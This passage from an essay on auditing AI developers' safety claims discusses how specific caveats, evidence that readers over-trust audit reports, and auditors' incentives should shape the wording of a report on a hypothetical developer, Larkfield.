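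The objection does hold against general caveats. "Actual results will probably differ" could appear in any report on any prediction, and it gives readers no information about Larkfield. Useful caveats contain a number, a date or an event, such as the 25% or the new tool. An auditor who has written four general warnings and one specific one should probably cut the general warnings to a single sentence, so that readers notice the specific one.

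The other objection is that any signature creates confidence that the work doesn't justify, however careful the wording. Quick cites decent evidence for this. In a 1994 survey of American investors, 47% wanted absolute assurance that accounts contained no material errors, and 71% wanted it for fraud. No audit provides absolute assurance. In a British experiment, MBA students who read a longer, more explanatory audit report had higher expectations about matters the report didn't cover. Adding explanations can therefore make the problem worse, which is why the sentence about not examining the safeguards comes so early in Larkfield's report.

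The auditor's incentives make this more serious. Scholl points out that the accountants of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of only $745,000, and argues that some buyers of AI may prefer an auditor who asks for little. No wording can fix this, since an auditor afraid of losing the client can write a perfectly worded report on a claim chosen for being easy to pass.

But readers aren't always overconfident. In the Bhaskar experiment, the students were no more confident than the auditors when the report gave reasonable assurance, and in the Schelluch and Gay study, the public trusted forecasts less than the auditors did. If an auditor refuses to sign, the developer will publish its claim anyway, and readers will have only the developer's word for it. Whether people trust an unaudited safety claim too much or too little is an open question, and the answer probably differs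 between a regulator and a teenager using a chatbot.

Before signing the report, the auditor can check how readers interpret it by giving the draft to 50 of Larkfield's customers and asking whether the auditor has concluded that the model is below the threshold. If more than a few answer yes, the auditor should rewrite the report and test it on another 50. This would cost very little compared with a trial with 150 volunteers.
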